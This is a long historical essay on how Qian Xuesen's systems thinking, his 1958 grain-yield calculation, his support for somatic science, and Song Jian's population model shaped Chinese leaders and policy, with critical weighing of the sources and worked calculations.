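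Qian rejected the slogan as a guide to reforming a whole society because he thought its parts could not change separately. In an essay published on 15 April 1989, he described the economy, politics and ideology as subsystems of one society. If they developed out of step, he warned, the whole could go "from order to disorder, chaos, and collapse". The previous summer, for example, the leadership had announced that it would free more prices. City residents, expecting inflation, emptied the shops and withdrew their savings, and the leadership soon retreated. The panic spread because people expected every price to rise, so the leadership could not have learned much about it from a trial in a single market.

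Qian's remedy was an overall design department for the state. Natural scientists, social scientists and engineers would study the country as a whole, model proposed reforms together and advise the leaders, who would still make the decisions. He repeatedly urged the leadership to create such a department, but it had not done so by the time he died in 2009.

Qian's own theory gives reasons to doubt that central design would have worked. If no computer can predict an open complex giant system, designers in Beijing will get a great deal wrong. A trial in one county shows how people really behave, and if it fails, it harms only that county. A county can try out a farming contract this way, but trials are of little use for changes whose effects cross county borders, such as a new currency. So whether Qian was right depends on the reform, and it's not obvious that most of China's reforms needed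 a central design.

### The wording, leader by leader

| Year | Leader | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Jiang Zemin | Report to the 14th Party Congress | Building a market economy is a complex task of "social systems engineering" |
| 2007 | Hu Jintao | Report to the 17th Party Congress | The "fundamental method" is *tongchou jiangu*, taking all sides into account |
| 2010 | Hu Jintao | Party proposals for the next five-year plan | Reform needs more "top-level design" |
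| 2013 | Xi Jinping | Speech explaining a reform decision | Reform is "complex systems engineering" |
| 2017 | Xi Jinping | Revised Party constitution | Reform should be more systematic, holistic and coordinated |
| 2020 | Xi Jinping | Party proposals for the next five-year plan | A "systems mindset" is a guiding principle |

Zhao Ziyang may have used Qian's language earlier. The China Aerospace Studies Institute attributes similar wording to Zhao's report to the 13th Party Congress in 1987, but its source is a lecture Qian gave on 15 May of that year. The congress sat from 25 October to 1 November, according to China Daily's *中共十三大 the 13th National Congress of the CPC* (2021), so Qian could not have been quoting Zhao's report to it. Zhao may have used the phrase on some earlier occasion, but the evidence that he borrowed it from Qian would then be Qian's own account.

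Jiang's use of the phrase is better documented, because it occurs in the report he delivered in 1992 on behalf of the CPC Central Committee. He used it to explain why building a market economy would take a long time. ChinaFile reports that the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, taught Qian's ideas in the 1990s, and that scholars credit them with influencing Jiang's political theories. But Jiang was an electrical engineer who had run factories and a ministry, so he could have learned to speak of systems engineering without Qian.

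The best evidence for any leader concerns Hu, who named the scientist, the text and the idea. On 19 January 2008 he visited Qian, then aged 96, and said he had read one of Qian's reports while studying at the Central Party School in the early 1980s. Hu recalled that it taught the need to grasp complicated problems as a whole and weigh all the factors. He connected this to his own doctrine, the "scientific outlook on development", and to taking all sides into account. But he was also being polite to a national hero in front of reporters, and he did not claim that the report had changed his mind.

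Hu's phrase *tongchou jiangu* did not come from Qian either. Mao had used it in a famous 1957 speech, when Qian was still building a missile academy and had published nothing on governing a society. Hu called it the fundamental method of his doctrine in the CPC Central Committee's 2007 congress report, *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*. Qian may have given Hu a new reason to like this old Party slogan.

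### Top-level design under Xi

"Top-level design" is the Party's term for planning reform as a whole from the centre. The idea resembles Qian's proposal, but the term comes from a different branch of engineering, where designers settle a system's overall structure before its details. Qian's usual term was "overall design". The Party adopted "top-level design" in 2010, under Hu, and Xi made it standard in his speeches.

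Xi endorsed both Qian's approach and the older slogan. At a Politburo study session on 31 December 2012, he called touching the stones a reform method suited to China's conditions. He also said that this method and top-level design formed a dialectical unity, according to Xinhua's *以更大的政治勇气和智慧深化改革 朝着十八大指引的改革开放方向前进* (2013). The two lecturers that day were a Party historian and a researcher from the state planning agency. The CPC Central Committee's *Decision of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2013) repeated the combination eleven months later. Officials explained it with practical cases, and People's Daily described how Zhongguancun in Beijing, Pudong in Shanghai and Guangdong province had tried out simpler company registration before the government extended it nationwide. In this version, the centre designs reforms partly by choosing among local experiments.

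Xi (2013), in *Explanation of the CPC Central Committee Decision*, used the phrase "complex systems engineering" to argue that reform was too complex for one or a few departments to manage and therefore needed a higher body to lead it. In Chinese political speech, "systems engineering" often means only that something is large and has many connected parts, and Xi's argument works just as well with that meaning.

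Xi chaired the new body, a leading group. China Daily's *全面深化改革 (Quan mian shen hua gai ge)* (2013) lists the group's duties as arranging, coordinating and supervising both the overall design of reform and its implementation. Unlike the missile programme, which kept design and command apart, the leading group gave both to the same senior politicians. It met Qian's demand that someone look at reform as a whole, but it was not the expert department he had wanted.

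These texts are also not simply a leader's own words. A congress report formally comes from the outgoing Central Committee, and Xi gave his 2013 explanation on behalf of the Politburo. The Chinese text of that explanation, printed in Xinyang Daily as *关于《中共中央关于全面深化改革若干重大问题的决定》的说明* (2013), shows how such wording develops. Xi traces the Party's formula on the role of the market through four congresses, each of which changed it slightly, and adds that many participants in the latest consultation had asked for a further change. With so many people involved, one of Qian's phrases could enter a speech through a drafter who had once taken a course in systems engineering.

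The 2017 Party constitution shows the same mixture as the 2013 decision. It calls for more systematic and coordinated reform and, in the same sentence, for members to explore boldly and open new paths in practice. The "systems mindset" of 2020 is more philosophical. *习近平治国理政方法论的总体系统观*, an interview with the philosopher Lu Pinyue, notes that no plenary session of the Central Committee had listed it as a principle before. Xi explained it to the 20th Party Congress in 2022 by saying that all things are connected and depend on one another, and that people can grasp how things develop only by viewing them as connected, systematic and changing. He did not mention models or design departments. The Party used the term again in a 2024 reform decision, for balancing pairs of aims such as efficiency and fairness, or development and security.

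The leaders' language matches Qian's more closely on a much narrower subject, the "technological sciences", which he described in lectures in China in 1947 as a bridge between pure science and engineering. Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *对钱学森技术科学思想的再认识*, compare this with a May 2021 speech in which Xi called modern engineering and technological sciences an indispensable bridge between scientific principles and industry. Xi or his speechwriters may well have taken the image from Qian. But Yang, Lin and Liang (2023), in *技术科学的学科体系、学术体系与话语体系*, find that the idea lacked steady support for more than 60 years after Qian set it out in a 1957 essay, so if Qian was the source, his argument was available to the leadership for decades before they found a use for it.

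### Other sources of the same language

Chinese Communists had a holistic philosophy long before they had systems engineering. Friedrich Engels described dialectics as the science of universal connections, and in his 1938 textbook on the subject Stalin told Party members everywhere to see nature as a connected whole. In 1949 Mao compared leading a Party committee to playing the piano, where all ten fingers have to move together. Xi's 2022 explanation of the systems mindset is close to Engels's description of dialectics and could have come from any Party textbook.

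Qian deliberately tied his science to this philosophy. His protégé Song Jian (2001), in *向钱学森院士学习*, wrote that Qian had openly placed all modern sciences within a body of knowledge guided by Marxist dialectical materialism. This makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. When Qian and a general secretary both said that everything is connected, Qian may have been repeating the Party's own philosophy. The leaders would then have had good reason to select him for honours without learning anything new from him.

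There are also older Chinese sources. Song and Lü trace Qian's thought to Chinese tradition and modern science as well as Marxism, though they write partly to encourage "cultural confidence", a Party slogan. Xi used the tradition directly in his 2013 explanation, quoting a late Qing saying that someone who does not plan for the whole cannot plan for a part.

Economists offered the leaders another route to the same conclusion. In the mid-1980s Wu Jinglian, Zhou Xiaochuan and others argued that China should reform prices, taxes and enterprises together, because factories free to choose what they make will make the wrong things if prices are distorted. Zhao tried such a programme in 1986 and then dropped it. When Jiang called the market economy a piece of social systems engineering in 1992, he was talking about the economists' subject. Zhou had a doctorate in systems engineering, so some of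 Qian's influence may have reached the leaders through economists like him. But the economists also had evidence from Eastern Europe, where partial reforms had gone badly, so they did not need Qian's work to see that prices and enterprises interact.

The Soviet case suggests that a Communist leadership could take up this language without someone like Qian. Soviet Communists endorsed cybernetics in their 1961 Party programme and later spoke of the "scientific management of society". China's leaders in the 1980s were also surrounded by people who had discovered systems theory, cybernetics and information theory at about the same time, many of them from foreign books.

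Much of the writing that credits Qian comes from his students and admirers. Song Jian, who owed part of his career to Qian, reported that many people in science and beyond had accepted Qian's ideas on systems. Ma goes much further in *学习“钱学森的科学思想”*, describing Qian as the kind of man China produces once in several centuries, unsurpassed by any master anywhere. Scholars who disagree get less attention. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's study mentions some who dislike Qian's use of Marxist philosophy, some who doubt that China needed its own school of systems engineering, and some who treat the subject as a branch of mathematics. It leaves their views aside because it aims to explain the mainstream. That's reasonable for a guide to Qian's school, but the study's claim that he had a profound impact therefore rests mostly on accounts by people who already believed he did.

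### Surveillance and social management

Some writers believe Qian influenced how the Party watches and controls people as well as how it talks. In her 2017 doctoral thesis, *Programming China*, Samantha Hoffman studied "social management", the Party's system for preventing unrest and keeping people in line, and traced part of its design to Qian's systems engineering. She argued that it works somewhat like the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious thought.

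According to Chin and Lin, the leadership learned from the 1989 protests that a small event could nearly bring it down, and Qian's ideas offered a way to detect trouble early. They see his influence in two projects of the early 2000s. *Grid management* divided city neighbourhoods into squares and gave each a manager, who reported to the police, took photographs and stepped in when trouble was developing. The *Golden Shield* combined internet filtering, a network linking the Ministry of Public Security to local police, and a national database of every adult's identity number and personal details. Its planners also intended to add speech and face recognition.

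The grid resembles the feedback loops of 1954 cybernetics, which engineers everywhere knew, rather than Qian's later theory of society. A grid manager detects a disturbance, sends a signal and corrects the problem before it spreads. This requires neither the panel of economists nor the model of the economy that Qian's later theory involved. Most police forces would want earlier warning of trouble even if they had no interest in systems science.

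The Party also had older ways of doing the same work. Neighbourhood committees had kept watch on city residents since the 1950s, and household registration had recorded where everyone lived. The police would probably have digitised both as computers and cameras became cheaper. Chin and Lin note that the internet filter used firewall technology from the United States and Canada. They also report that both the grid and the Golden Shield broke down several times under Hu, sometimes badly enough to worry the leadership.

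Their account shows that Qian's ideas were available to officials, and the dates fit. It does not identify a planning document, official or meeting through which those ideas reached either project. A Ministry of Public Security design paper citing Qian's work would be much better evidence, especially if it predated the equipment contracts.

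## Did leaders believe Qian outside his own field?

Qian's success with missiles gave weight to his opinions on subjects he had never worked in. In 1958 he wrote that Chinese grain yields could rise more than twentyfold, and Mao later named the article among the things that had misled him. From about 1980 Qian vouched for people who claimed paranormal powers, and the leaders let research on those powers continue without adopting his view. The leaders' own wishes probably explain their responses better than Qian's prestige does. Mao had wanted to hear that harvests could rise sharply, while the leaders of the 1980s had no strong reason to want telepathy to be real.

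### Sunlight and grain

In 1958, the first year of the Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report record harvests, which the press called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. The writer Wu Xiaobo (2009), in an essay asking Qian to apologise, traces the term's first use to reports from Suiping county in Henan. The county claimed a wheat yield of 2,105 jin per mu on 8 June and more than 3,500 by 12 June. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.) On 16 June Qian published a short article for general readers on how much grain a mu could yield. Later accounts disagree about which publications carried it.

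Qian started with the sunlight that falls on a mu of land in a year. He assumed that plants could use 30 percent of it and that a fifth of what they made would be edible grain. He wrote that the resulting yield was more than 20 times the 2,000-odd jin that farmers were already reporting.

Wu's quotation from the article includes a second factor of 30 percent, for the light that plants turn into food, but this is probably a copying error. In another article, for the magazine *Knowledge Is Power*, Qian estimated that a year's sunlight on one mu was equivalent to 940,000 jin of carbohydrate. Taking 30 percent of that, and then a fifth, gives 56,400 jin, which fits his "more than 20 times". If the 30 percent is applied twice before taking a fifth, the result is only about 17,000 jin.

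The magazine article set out a longer calculation:

| Assumption | Multiply by | Jin per mu |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight becomes plant matter | – | 940,000 |
| Leaves can use at most a sixth of the light | 1/6 | about 156,000 |
| Grain makes up half of the plant's weight | 1/2 | 78,000 |
| Cloud takes away a quarter of the sunshine | 3/4 | 58,500 |
| Crops grow only in the warm season | 2/3 | 39,000 |

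A wheat yield of 39,000 jin per mu is about 29 kilograms per square metre, enough to cover the field roughly four centimetres deep.

The multiplication is right, but the answer is an upper limit for a crop that lacks nothing except light. Real crops stop growing when they run short of anything they need. Wheat grain is about 2 percent nitrogen, so this harvest would remove some 780 jin of nitrogen from each mu. Replacing it would take nearly two tonnes of ammonium sulphate, a common fertiliser, on a plot smaller than three tennis courts. Qian did mention water and fertiliser in 1958, but he assumed the country would provide them and that yields could then keep rising.

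The calculated yield also depends heavily on the second line of the table, which Qian called an estimate of the maximum. If a real crop captures a sixtieth of the light rather than a sixth, the yield falls to 3,900 jin. Qian could have checked his figure against measured harvests from experimental farms, but the calculation as Wu quotes it includes no such measurements.

Even a correct limit would not have supported the reports from Henan. A limit of 39,000 jin rules out a claim of 50,000, but a claim of 3,500 can be below the limit and still be false. Qian made it easy to mistake the limit for support because he treated the reported yields as real and asked only how much higher they could go.

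### What Mao said about the article

By the summer of 1959, parts of the countryside were short of food, and the leadership met at Lushan, a mountain resort, to review the Leap. On the night of 11 July, Mao talked with a small group that included Li Rui, one of his secretaries, and Zhou Xiaozhou, the Party chief of Hunan. In the version Wu quotes, Mao said that daring thought and action had peaked at the Party congress session of May 1958. He said that "Qian Xuesen's article" and a stream of good news came next, so "of course" people had begun to think wildly.

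Li Rui put it more strongly in a later book, writing that a famous scientist had backed up the fantastic harvest figures, that Mao believed him, and that for a time Mao worried about having too much grain. Iris Chang quoted this passage in her biography of Qian, in a chapter that the mainland Chinese edition cut from 30 pages to about one. Hua Xinmin and Zuoyue Wang (2021) published a Chinese translation of the chapter in *历史研究遭遇政治规矩* and believe censorship rules explain the cut.

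Mao's remark confirms that he knew of the article, which is more than historians can establish for most scientific advice to Chinese leaders. But he listed it as one of several causes of a failure for which he was chiefly responsible, and it suited him to share the blame with a scientist. Li Rui's statement that Mao "believed" the scientist is an interpretation, though Li knew Mao well enough for it to count as evidence.

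Mao had wanted large increases before he could have read the article. The *People's Daily* announced in its 1958 New Year's editorial that the Leap would carry China past Britain in industry (Li and Yang, 2005, *The Great Leap Forward*). The congress session that Mao remembered as the peak of daring took place in May, and Suiping made its first claims in early June. Lower-level officials made the inflated reports under pressure from above. Mao admitted this in April 1959, when he wrote to officials throughout the country that their superiors had forced many of the lies out of them.

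Mao was also selective about which scientists he listened to. In the campaign against "four pests" that he announced in January 1958, Chinese citizens banged pots to keep sparrows from landing until the birds were exhausted. Chang writes that Mao, who distrusted intellectuals, ignored warnings about the ecological consequences. Insects later damaged the crops that sparrows had protected. So in one year Mao disregarded people who knew something about the ecology of farming and gave weight to a rocket engineer who promised abundance.

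Even so, there are signs that Mao sincerely overestimated future harvests. He proposed planting crops on a third of China's farmland and trees and flowers on another third, and leaving the rest fallow. Some areas tried it, and in spring 1959 farmers sowed 90 million mu less than in 1957, though a shortage of labour also contributed. If Mao had wanted high figures only for propaganda, he would have had no reason to take land out of production. But he could have formed this belief from official reports alone. In July 1958 the Ministry of Agriculture announced that the summer harvest had risen by 69 percent.

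Luo Pinghan, a historian at the Central Party School whom Wu quotes, argues that Mao, who came from a farming family, only half believed the reports until scientific arguments persuaded him that such yields were possible. This is plausible, because Mao knew roughly what a mu of land produced but could not judge a calculation about photosynthesis. Qian's article may therefore have removed one of his reasons for doubt. However, Luo wrote this long afterwards and inferred Mao's doubts.

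### From a false belief to a famine

Critics of Qian have gone much further. Xu Liangying, a physicist and historian of science, told Chang that the article had a terrible effect on Mao and undoubtedly contributed to the famine that followed, which killed tens of millions of people.

The state required villages to sell it set amounts of grain at fixed prices. Yang Jisheng, in *大躍進中的糧食問題*, finds that it took about 108 billion jin from a harvest of 339 billion in 1954–55. He estimates that this was 7 billion too much, and parts of the countryside went hungry. In late 1958 the leaders planned to collect 120 billion jin. They thought the villages could spare this much because some officials claimed a harvest of 900 billion or even 1,000 billion, and the leadership agreed to publish a figure of 750 billion. Wu puts the real harvest at around 400 billion.

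Li and Yang report that grain output then fell by 15 percent in 1959 and another 16 percent over the next two years. An earlier paper, *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001), attributes the disaster to a "systemic failure in central planning", encouraged by unrealistic expectations for agriculture. Qian's article helped make those expectations respectable. But local officials had begun exaggerating their harvests before he wrote, and the state based its demands on their figures, so the famine would probably have happened without him. Wu argues that after Qian's articles the claims jumped from thousands of jin per mu to tens of thousands. That is possible, but the claims were already rising fast. Suiping's had grown by two-thirds in four days.

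### Why no one corrected him

The physicist Fang Lizhi wrote to friends that the calculation was completely wrong, but that nobody had the authority or the freedom to criticise it, even on grounds of physics. The Anti-Rightist campaign of 1957 had shown scientists that they could be punished for criticism. One of its targets was Qian Weichang, a specialist in mechanics who had worked with Qian Xuesen in California and helped draft a statement asking for more academic freedom. Qian Xuesen joined the attack on him in the *People's Daily* that July.

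Chang could not determine whether Qian Xuesen believed his own grain figures. In April 1958 Qian had published a self-criticism that confessed to bourgeois pessimism about rockets and declared that any difficulty could be overcome. He joined the Party at the end of the year. Some colleagues thought he wrote about grain to please Mao or protect himself. But a Chinese journalist told Chang that Qian still considered his grain article scientifically sound decades later, which would suggest he had meant it.

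Mao did have rival advice about the harvest figures. The best-known challenge came from the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had no scientific training. He doubted the estimates at a meeting in Wuhan in late 1958, and Tan Zhenlin, who was in charge of agriculture, gently complained that Peng doubted everything. Peng then toured villages in Hunan, where he found that the officials behind one exhibition had swapped a plot's high yield for 1957 with its low yield for 1958. He cabled that the state could safely collect only 90 billion jin. In July 1959 he put his wider concerns in a letter to Mao, who turned the Lushan meeting against him and removed him as minister.

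### Somatic science

Qian's other venture outside his field came after Mao's death, when he supported research into "exceptional functions". From 1979, newspapers and researchers reported people with such powers, including children who could read with their ears. Many believers thought that people could develop these powers through qigong, a family of breathing, movement and meditation exercises that aim to regulate *qi*, a vital energy in traditional Chinese medicine. Qian made the research part of what he called "somatic science", a new study of the human body that would also include Chinese medicine.

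Qian applied the same theory to the body as to society. He argued that the body was an open complex giant system, so scientists who examined it organ by organ might miss abilities that belonged to the whole. But that argument shows at most that such abilities are conceivable. As with the grain, Qian started with what nature might permit and then relied on what people said they had seen.

Qian had powerful allies. General Zhang Zhenhuan, a veteran of the defence science system, became the movement's chief organiser. Wu Shaozu, in the sports administration, and Lü Bingkui, in Chinese medicine, also supported it. The leading opponent was Yu Guangyuan, an economist and philosopher who had long held senior posts in science policy. Yu considered the demonstrations conjuring tricks and the whole field pseudoscience. He Zuoxiu, a physicist and member of the Academy of Sciences, agreed.

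Zha and McConnell's *Parapsychology in the People's Republic of China* describes how the two camps took their dispute to the highest political level. Opponents and supporters jointly tested the country's best-known psychics, but the result was inconclusive. The Party then ordered both sides to stop discussing the subject in public, an order usually summarised as neither to promote the powers nor to criticise them.

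In 1982 Qian wrote to Yu Wen, a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, to vouch for the powers. In an English version published by Nspirement, an online magazine sympathetic to his view, he pledges "on my honor and Party loyalty" that they are real. The exact wording is uncertain because the magazine is a weak source for it. If Qian did put it that way, he was asking an official to settle an experimental question by trusting him, and a sceptic would have had to challenge a national hero's honour as well as the evidence.

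The order hurt the critics more than the supporters, though it sounded even-handed. Supporters could keep experimenting without publicity, and from 1983 they did so at universities and especially at institutions linked to the defence sector. They also circulated publications privately. But Yu could not publicly expose a trick without breaking the order. Zha and McConnell estimate that perhaps 20 million people were practising qigong by the late 1980s, including some top Party leaders. In 1987 the authorities approved a national society for somatic science, with Zhang as its head and Qian as honorary chairman.

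The movement soon had a journal. The February 1991 issue of the *Chinese Journal of Somatic Science* (1991) opened with papers by Qian and Zhang, followed by reports on restoring a broken leaf and on "thought transference". Yu kept up his opposition, and in August the journal printed a reply to him, Nie (1991), *I Resolutely Support Scientific Research in ESP*. Nie was answering an article Yu had written by January 1989, so the dispute was public again well before official support ended.

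That support collapsed for political reasons, not because an experiment had failed. On 25 April 1999 about 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that had grown out of qigong, gathered around the Party's headquarters in Beijing. The government banned Falun Gong that July, and its campaign of repression also led to the break-up of most other qigong groups. The exercises survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Banned Falun Gong Sect Is Just Latest to Get China Exercised* reported that August that the Party was promoting Jiang Zemin's call for "righteous qi" as a remedy for corruption while it suppressed the sect.

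### Persuasion, cover and deference

Helen Wang (2020), in *Duty and Distinction*, argues that the state presented Qian as a model for scientists, whose new role was to be "public experts tasked with legitimizing state policy". The grain article fits her argument, because Qian wrote it for the public rather than as confidential advice, and it made a political campaign look scientific. Yet Mao seems to have taken it seriously himself. A leader who uses a respected scientist to justify a policy risks believing the propaganda, because he is no better able than the public to find the mistake. Mao's case combines justification and selection with some transmission, probably of the limited kind that Luo describes.

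Somatic science gave the leaders less political cover, and the evidence that Qian persuaded them is weaker. Some of them practised qigong, but people can do breathing exercises for their health without believing in telepathy. Officials also had other reasons to support qigong, since it offered the prospect of cheap medical care and a distinctively Chinese contribution to science. In a thesis on the state and qigong, Cramer finds that sincere belief coexisted with the impulse to measure and control it, both inside and outside the government. The order to stop public argument looks more like deference to Qian than agreement with him, because leaders who believed his claims would have had little reason to forbid him to promote them. They also left the laboratories open, though they could have closed them if they had simply sided with Yu.

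Qian faced more resistance in the 1980s partly because Yu had the rank to oppose him and no national campaign depended on Qian being right. In 1958 an agronomist who published ordinary yields from a trial plot would have been contradicting Mao as well as Qian. When the joint test in the 1980s settled nothing, the Party could have asked an independent group to repeat it under conditions both camps had accepted beforehand. Instead it told both camps to be quiet, and the experiments went on largely in defence institutions, where Qian had his strongest allies.

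## How did Song Jian's population model work?

Song Jian used a standard equation that tracks a population as it ages. His most alarming result, that China would have 4.26 billion people in 2080, came from assuming that women would keep having three children each for a century. As with Qian's estimate of grain yields, the mathematics was sound but the assumption was very unlikely to hold.

### From missiles to birth rates

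Song studied in Moscow in the 1950s under A. A. Feldbaum, a pioneer of optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system towards a target. He returned to China in 1960 to work on missile guidance, and Qian later chose him as co-author of a revised edition of *Engineering Cybernetics*. Most defence scientists had kept working under Mao, but Chinese demography had been "essentially demolished", according to Susan Greenhalgh, who is quoted in an extract from the journal *Science* in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010).

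In 1975 Song visited the University of Twente in the Netherlands with a Chinese delegation and met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder. They met again three years later at a conference in Finland. Olsder recalled their conversations in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2024) reposted. He said he had told Song how warnings about the planet's limited resources had inspired him and other mathematicians, and how they could apply their models to birth rates. He recalled that Song was very interested in the modelling.

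The best-known of those warnings was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sponsored by the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. It used a computer simulation of the world economy to conclude that growth in population and industry would run into physical limits within a hundred years. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to the Club of Rome's work. Economists had attacked this kind of modelling well before Song took it up. In "Measurement without Data" (1973), for example, William Nordhaus criticised a forerunner of the 1972 simulation.

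Greenhalgh writes in *Missile Science, Population Science* that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified what he borrowed. In the 1972 simulation, people wanted fewer children as they grew richer, so birth rates could fall without government action. An important difference in Song's model was that the modeller chose the fertility rate.

### The model in words and symbols

Song's model worked like a list of the number of women in China at each age. Each year, some women die, at a rate that depends on their age, and the survivors move down one line. Newborn girls fill the top line, and their number depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children those women have. Repeating these steps a hundred times gives a projection for a century.

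Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, set out the equations, which Song solved numerically in 1979. Their version counts only women, because the number of women limits the number of births. If f(t, a) is the number of women of age a at time t, then

∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂a = −μ(a) f(t, a)

The left side is the rate at which a group's size changes as time passes and its members grow older. The right side subtracts deaths, with μ(a) as the death rate at age a. If the rate at 30 is 0.002 a year, a million women aged 30 become about 998,000 women aged 31.

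Births need a separate equation for age zero, called a boundary condition:

f(t, 0) = η ∫ β(a) f(t, a) da

Here β(a) is the yearly birth rate of women aged a, and η is the share of babies who are girls, about 0.48 in China in 1981. The integral adds up the births to women of every age. The total area under β is the total fertility rate, F, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted through her life. Writing β(a) as F × h(a), where h describes the ages at which women tend to give birth, turns the condition into

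f(t, 0) = ηF ∫ h(a) f(t, a) da

If F halves, the number of newborn girls halves at once. It falls again a generation later, because there are then fewer mothers.

A population stays the same size in the long run if newborn girls go on to have an average of one daughter each. Suppose 48 percent of babies are girls and 96 percent of girls live to the age at which women typically give birth. Women must then have an average of 1/(0.48 × 0.96), or about 2.17, children each. Song's *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women* gives the same figure for China and calls it the critical fertility rate.

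Above that rate the population eventually grows without limit, and below it the population dwindles. An engineer would call this positive feedback, because extra girls become extra mothers, who have more girls. An autopilot, by contrast, makes corrections that shrink an error. The term "positive feedback" also appears in the library record for Song and Yu Jingyuan's English paper, *On stability theory of population systems and critical fertility rates* (1981).

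Demographers had been calculating replacement fertility since before the Second World War, so Song exaggerated when he claimed that his formula had ended their years of guesswork. The technical objections to the formula were minor. Hu and Wang (1983), in *Discussion on Critical Fertility Rates of Women in Stability Theory*, found the version of the formula for separate age groups easier to use and closer to reality than the version for continuous ages.

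Mathematicians abroad noticed the work. An international association for mathematical modelling gave Song its Albert Einstein Award in 1987, according to the publisher of *Population System Control*, a book he wrote with Yu. The population biologist Joel Cohen reviewed the book at some length for the applied mathematics journal *SIAM Review* in *Population System Control (Jian Song and Jingyuan Yu)* (1990). But the award is not evidence that Song chose realistic numbers for his model.

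### Fertility as the control variable

A missile engineer cannot change gravity or the wind, but he can move the fins. Births play the role of the fins in the population equation, because the past has already fixed the number of people at each age and no government wants to raise the death rate. F is the simplest way to describe births, so the engineer sets a target population and looks for the path of F that reaches it.

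Yu Jingyuan and two colleagues later formalised this search in *Optimal Control of Population System* (Yu, Guo and Zhu 1989). They used a quadratic performance index, which scores a plan by adding up squared quantities such as its distance from the target. Missing the target by 200 million people therefore counts four times as heavily as missing it by 100 million. The plan with the best score is optimal only for what the modeller chose to count. If the score leaves out the cost of pensions, a plan that leaves few workers to pay for them can still score best.

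Song's own plan was to cut fertility to one child per couple by 1985, hold it there for 20 to 40 years, and then raise it slowly to the replacement level of about 2.1. This resembles a strategy from control engineering, where the fastest way to reach a target is often to push the control as far as it will go, hold it there, and release it near the end.

A modeller could accept Song's equation without accepting a limit of one child, because a government could instead try to control the time between births. Wang and colleagues modelled a rule that lets a woman have any number of children but makes her wait between them. Starting from the birth and death rates of 1981, they found that a wait of about 39 months would have been enough to turn long-run growth into decline. The calculation assumes that everyone obeys, and the rule would still have intruded on families.

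### A century worked by hand

A much cruder version of the model shows where the billions come from. It starts with a country of 1,000 million people: 480 million aged 0–24, 320 million aged 25–49 and 200 million aged 50–74. Every 25 years the oldest group dies and the other two move up one place. The people who have just entered the middle group then have all their children, F/2 per person because every child has two parents.

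At three children per woman, the 480 million young people become parents and have 480 × 1.5 = 720 million children. The 320 million former parents become the old. The new total is 720 + 480 + 320 = 1,520 million. The same steps give the rest of the table, in millions.

| Years from the start | Three children | Two children | One child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 1,520 | 1,280 | 1,040 |
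| 50 | 2,280 | 1,440 | 840 |
| 75 | 3,420 | 1,440 | 420 |
| 100 | 5,130 | 1,440 | 210 |

The population in the two-child column grows by 44 percent even though each couple only replaces itself. The country starts with many young people and keeps growing until they are old, which demographers call momentum. In *Population and Employment in China*, Keyfitz (1982) calculated this more carefully and found that even if births had dropped to replacement in 1980, China's population would have passed 1.5 billion by 2075. So Song was right that stopping growth quickly would take fewer than two children per couple. The table shows that even one child per woman doesn't stop it at once.

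In the three-child column, each generation is 50% larger than the one before, so after four generations the youngest group is about five times as large. If women instead have three children for the first 25 years and two after that, the population levels off at 2,160 million rather than reaching 5,130 million. More than half of the 5,130 million therefore depends on assuming that later generations will want and have families as large as those of the first.

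### How likely was 4.26 billion?

Song's team ran the model at several fertility rates, and got 4.26 billion people by assuming a constant three children per woman. That was a reasonable way to project what would happen if nothing changed, since fertility in the late 1970s was around three, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. But fertility had been falling fast, so it was odd to hold the rate constant for a hundred years. Keyfitz cites estimates by the demographer Ansley Coale that births dropped from 27.3 million in 1970 to 16.2 million in 1977.

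China's growth rate was also a poor guide to its future growth. A population of about 980 million has to grow by about 1.5 percent a year to reach 4.26 billion in a century, and China's was growing at that pace in 1981. But Wang and colleagues calculate that if that year's birth and death rates had lasted, growth would eventually have slowed to about 0.5 percent a year. Part of the difference came from the unusually high share of young women in the population.

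Some demographers think that fertility would have stayed high without state pressure. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, repeats his estimate that China would have had a billion more people by 2060 if it had never imposed birth limits. He based it on 16 countries whose fertility in 1970 was close to China's, and other researchers objected as soon as he published it. Even his estimate implies a population far below Song's highest path. China now has about 1.4 billion people and is shrinking, so a billion more would mean fewer than 2.4 billion in 2060. Song's highest path reaches 4.26 billion in 2080, and a population growing steadily towards that figure would have passed 3.1 billion by 2060.

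The same method now produces the opposite result. Zhang (2025), in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations*, calculates that if the birth and death rates of 2023 persist, China will have only about 400 million people some time after 2083. Both results are useful illustrations of what the rates at the time imply, but they are not forecasts, because the rates of 1978 or 2023 will not determine how many children women have in the 2060s.

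### The "ideal" population

Song also needed a target population, and he put the ideal for China in a hundred years' time at about 650 to 700 million. According to Keyfitz, Song considered China's cultivated land, pasture and surface water, looked at how fast farming had developed abroad, and estimated that food production could rise by 150 percent over the century. He then assumed that each person should have 85 grams of protein a day, with 70 to 80 percent of it from animals. Under these assumptions, China could feed at most 680 million people. Separate calculations for fresh water and for capital gave similar results.

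These terms were generous, because if output rises to 2.5 times its old level while the population falls from 980 million to 680 million, each person has about 3.6 times as much food. With a quarter less food per person than that, the ceiling would rise to about 900 million, close to the population China already had. Song was estimating how many people could live very well on China's own land, under one guess about farming in 2080, rather than how many the country could keep alive. A richer China could also buy food abroad, as it now does on a large scale.

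Song's food, water and capital calculations all depend on a judgement about how much a person ought to have. The agreement between them would be stronger evidence if he had set each standard without knowing the other results.

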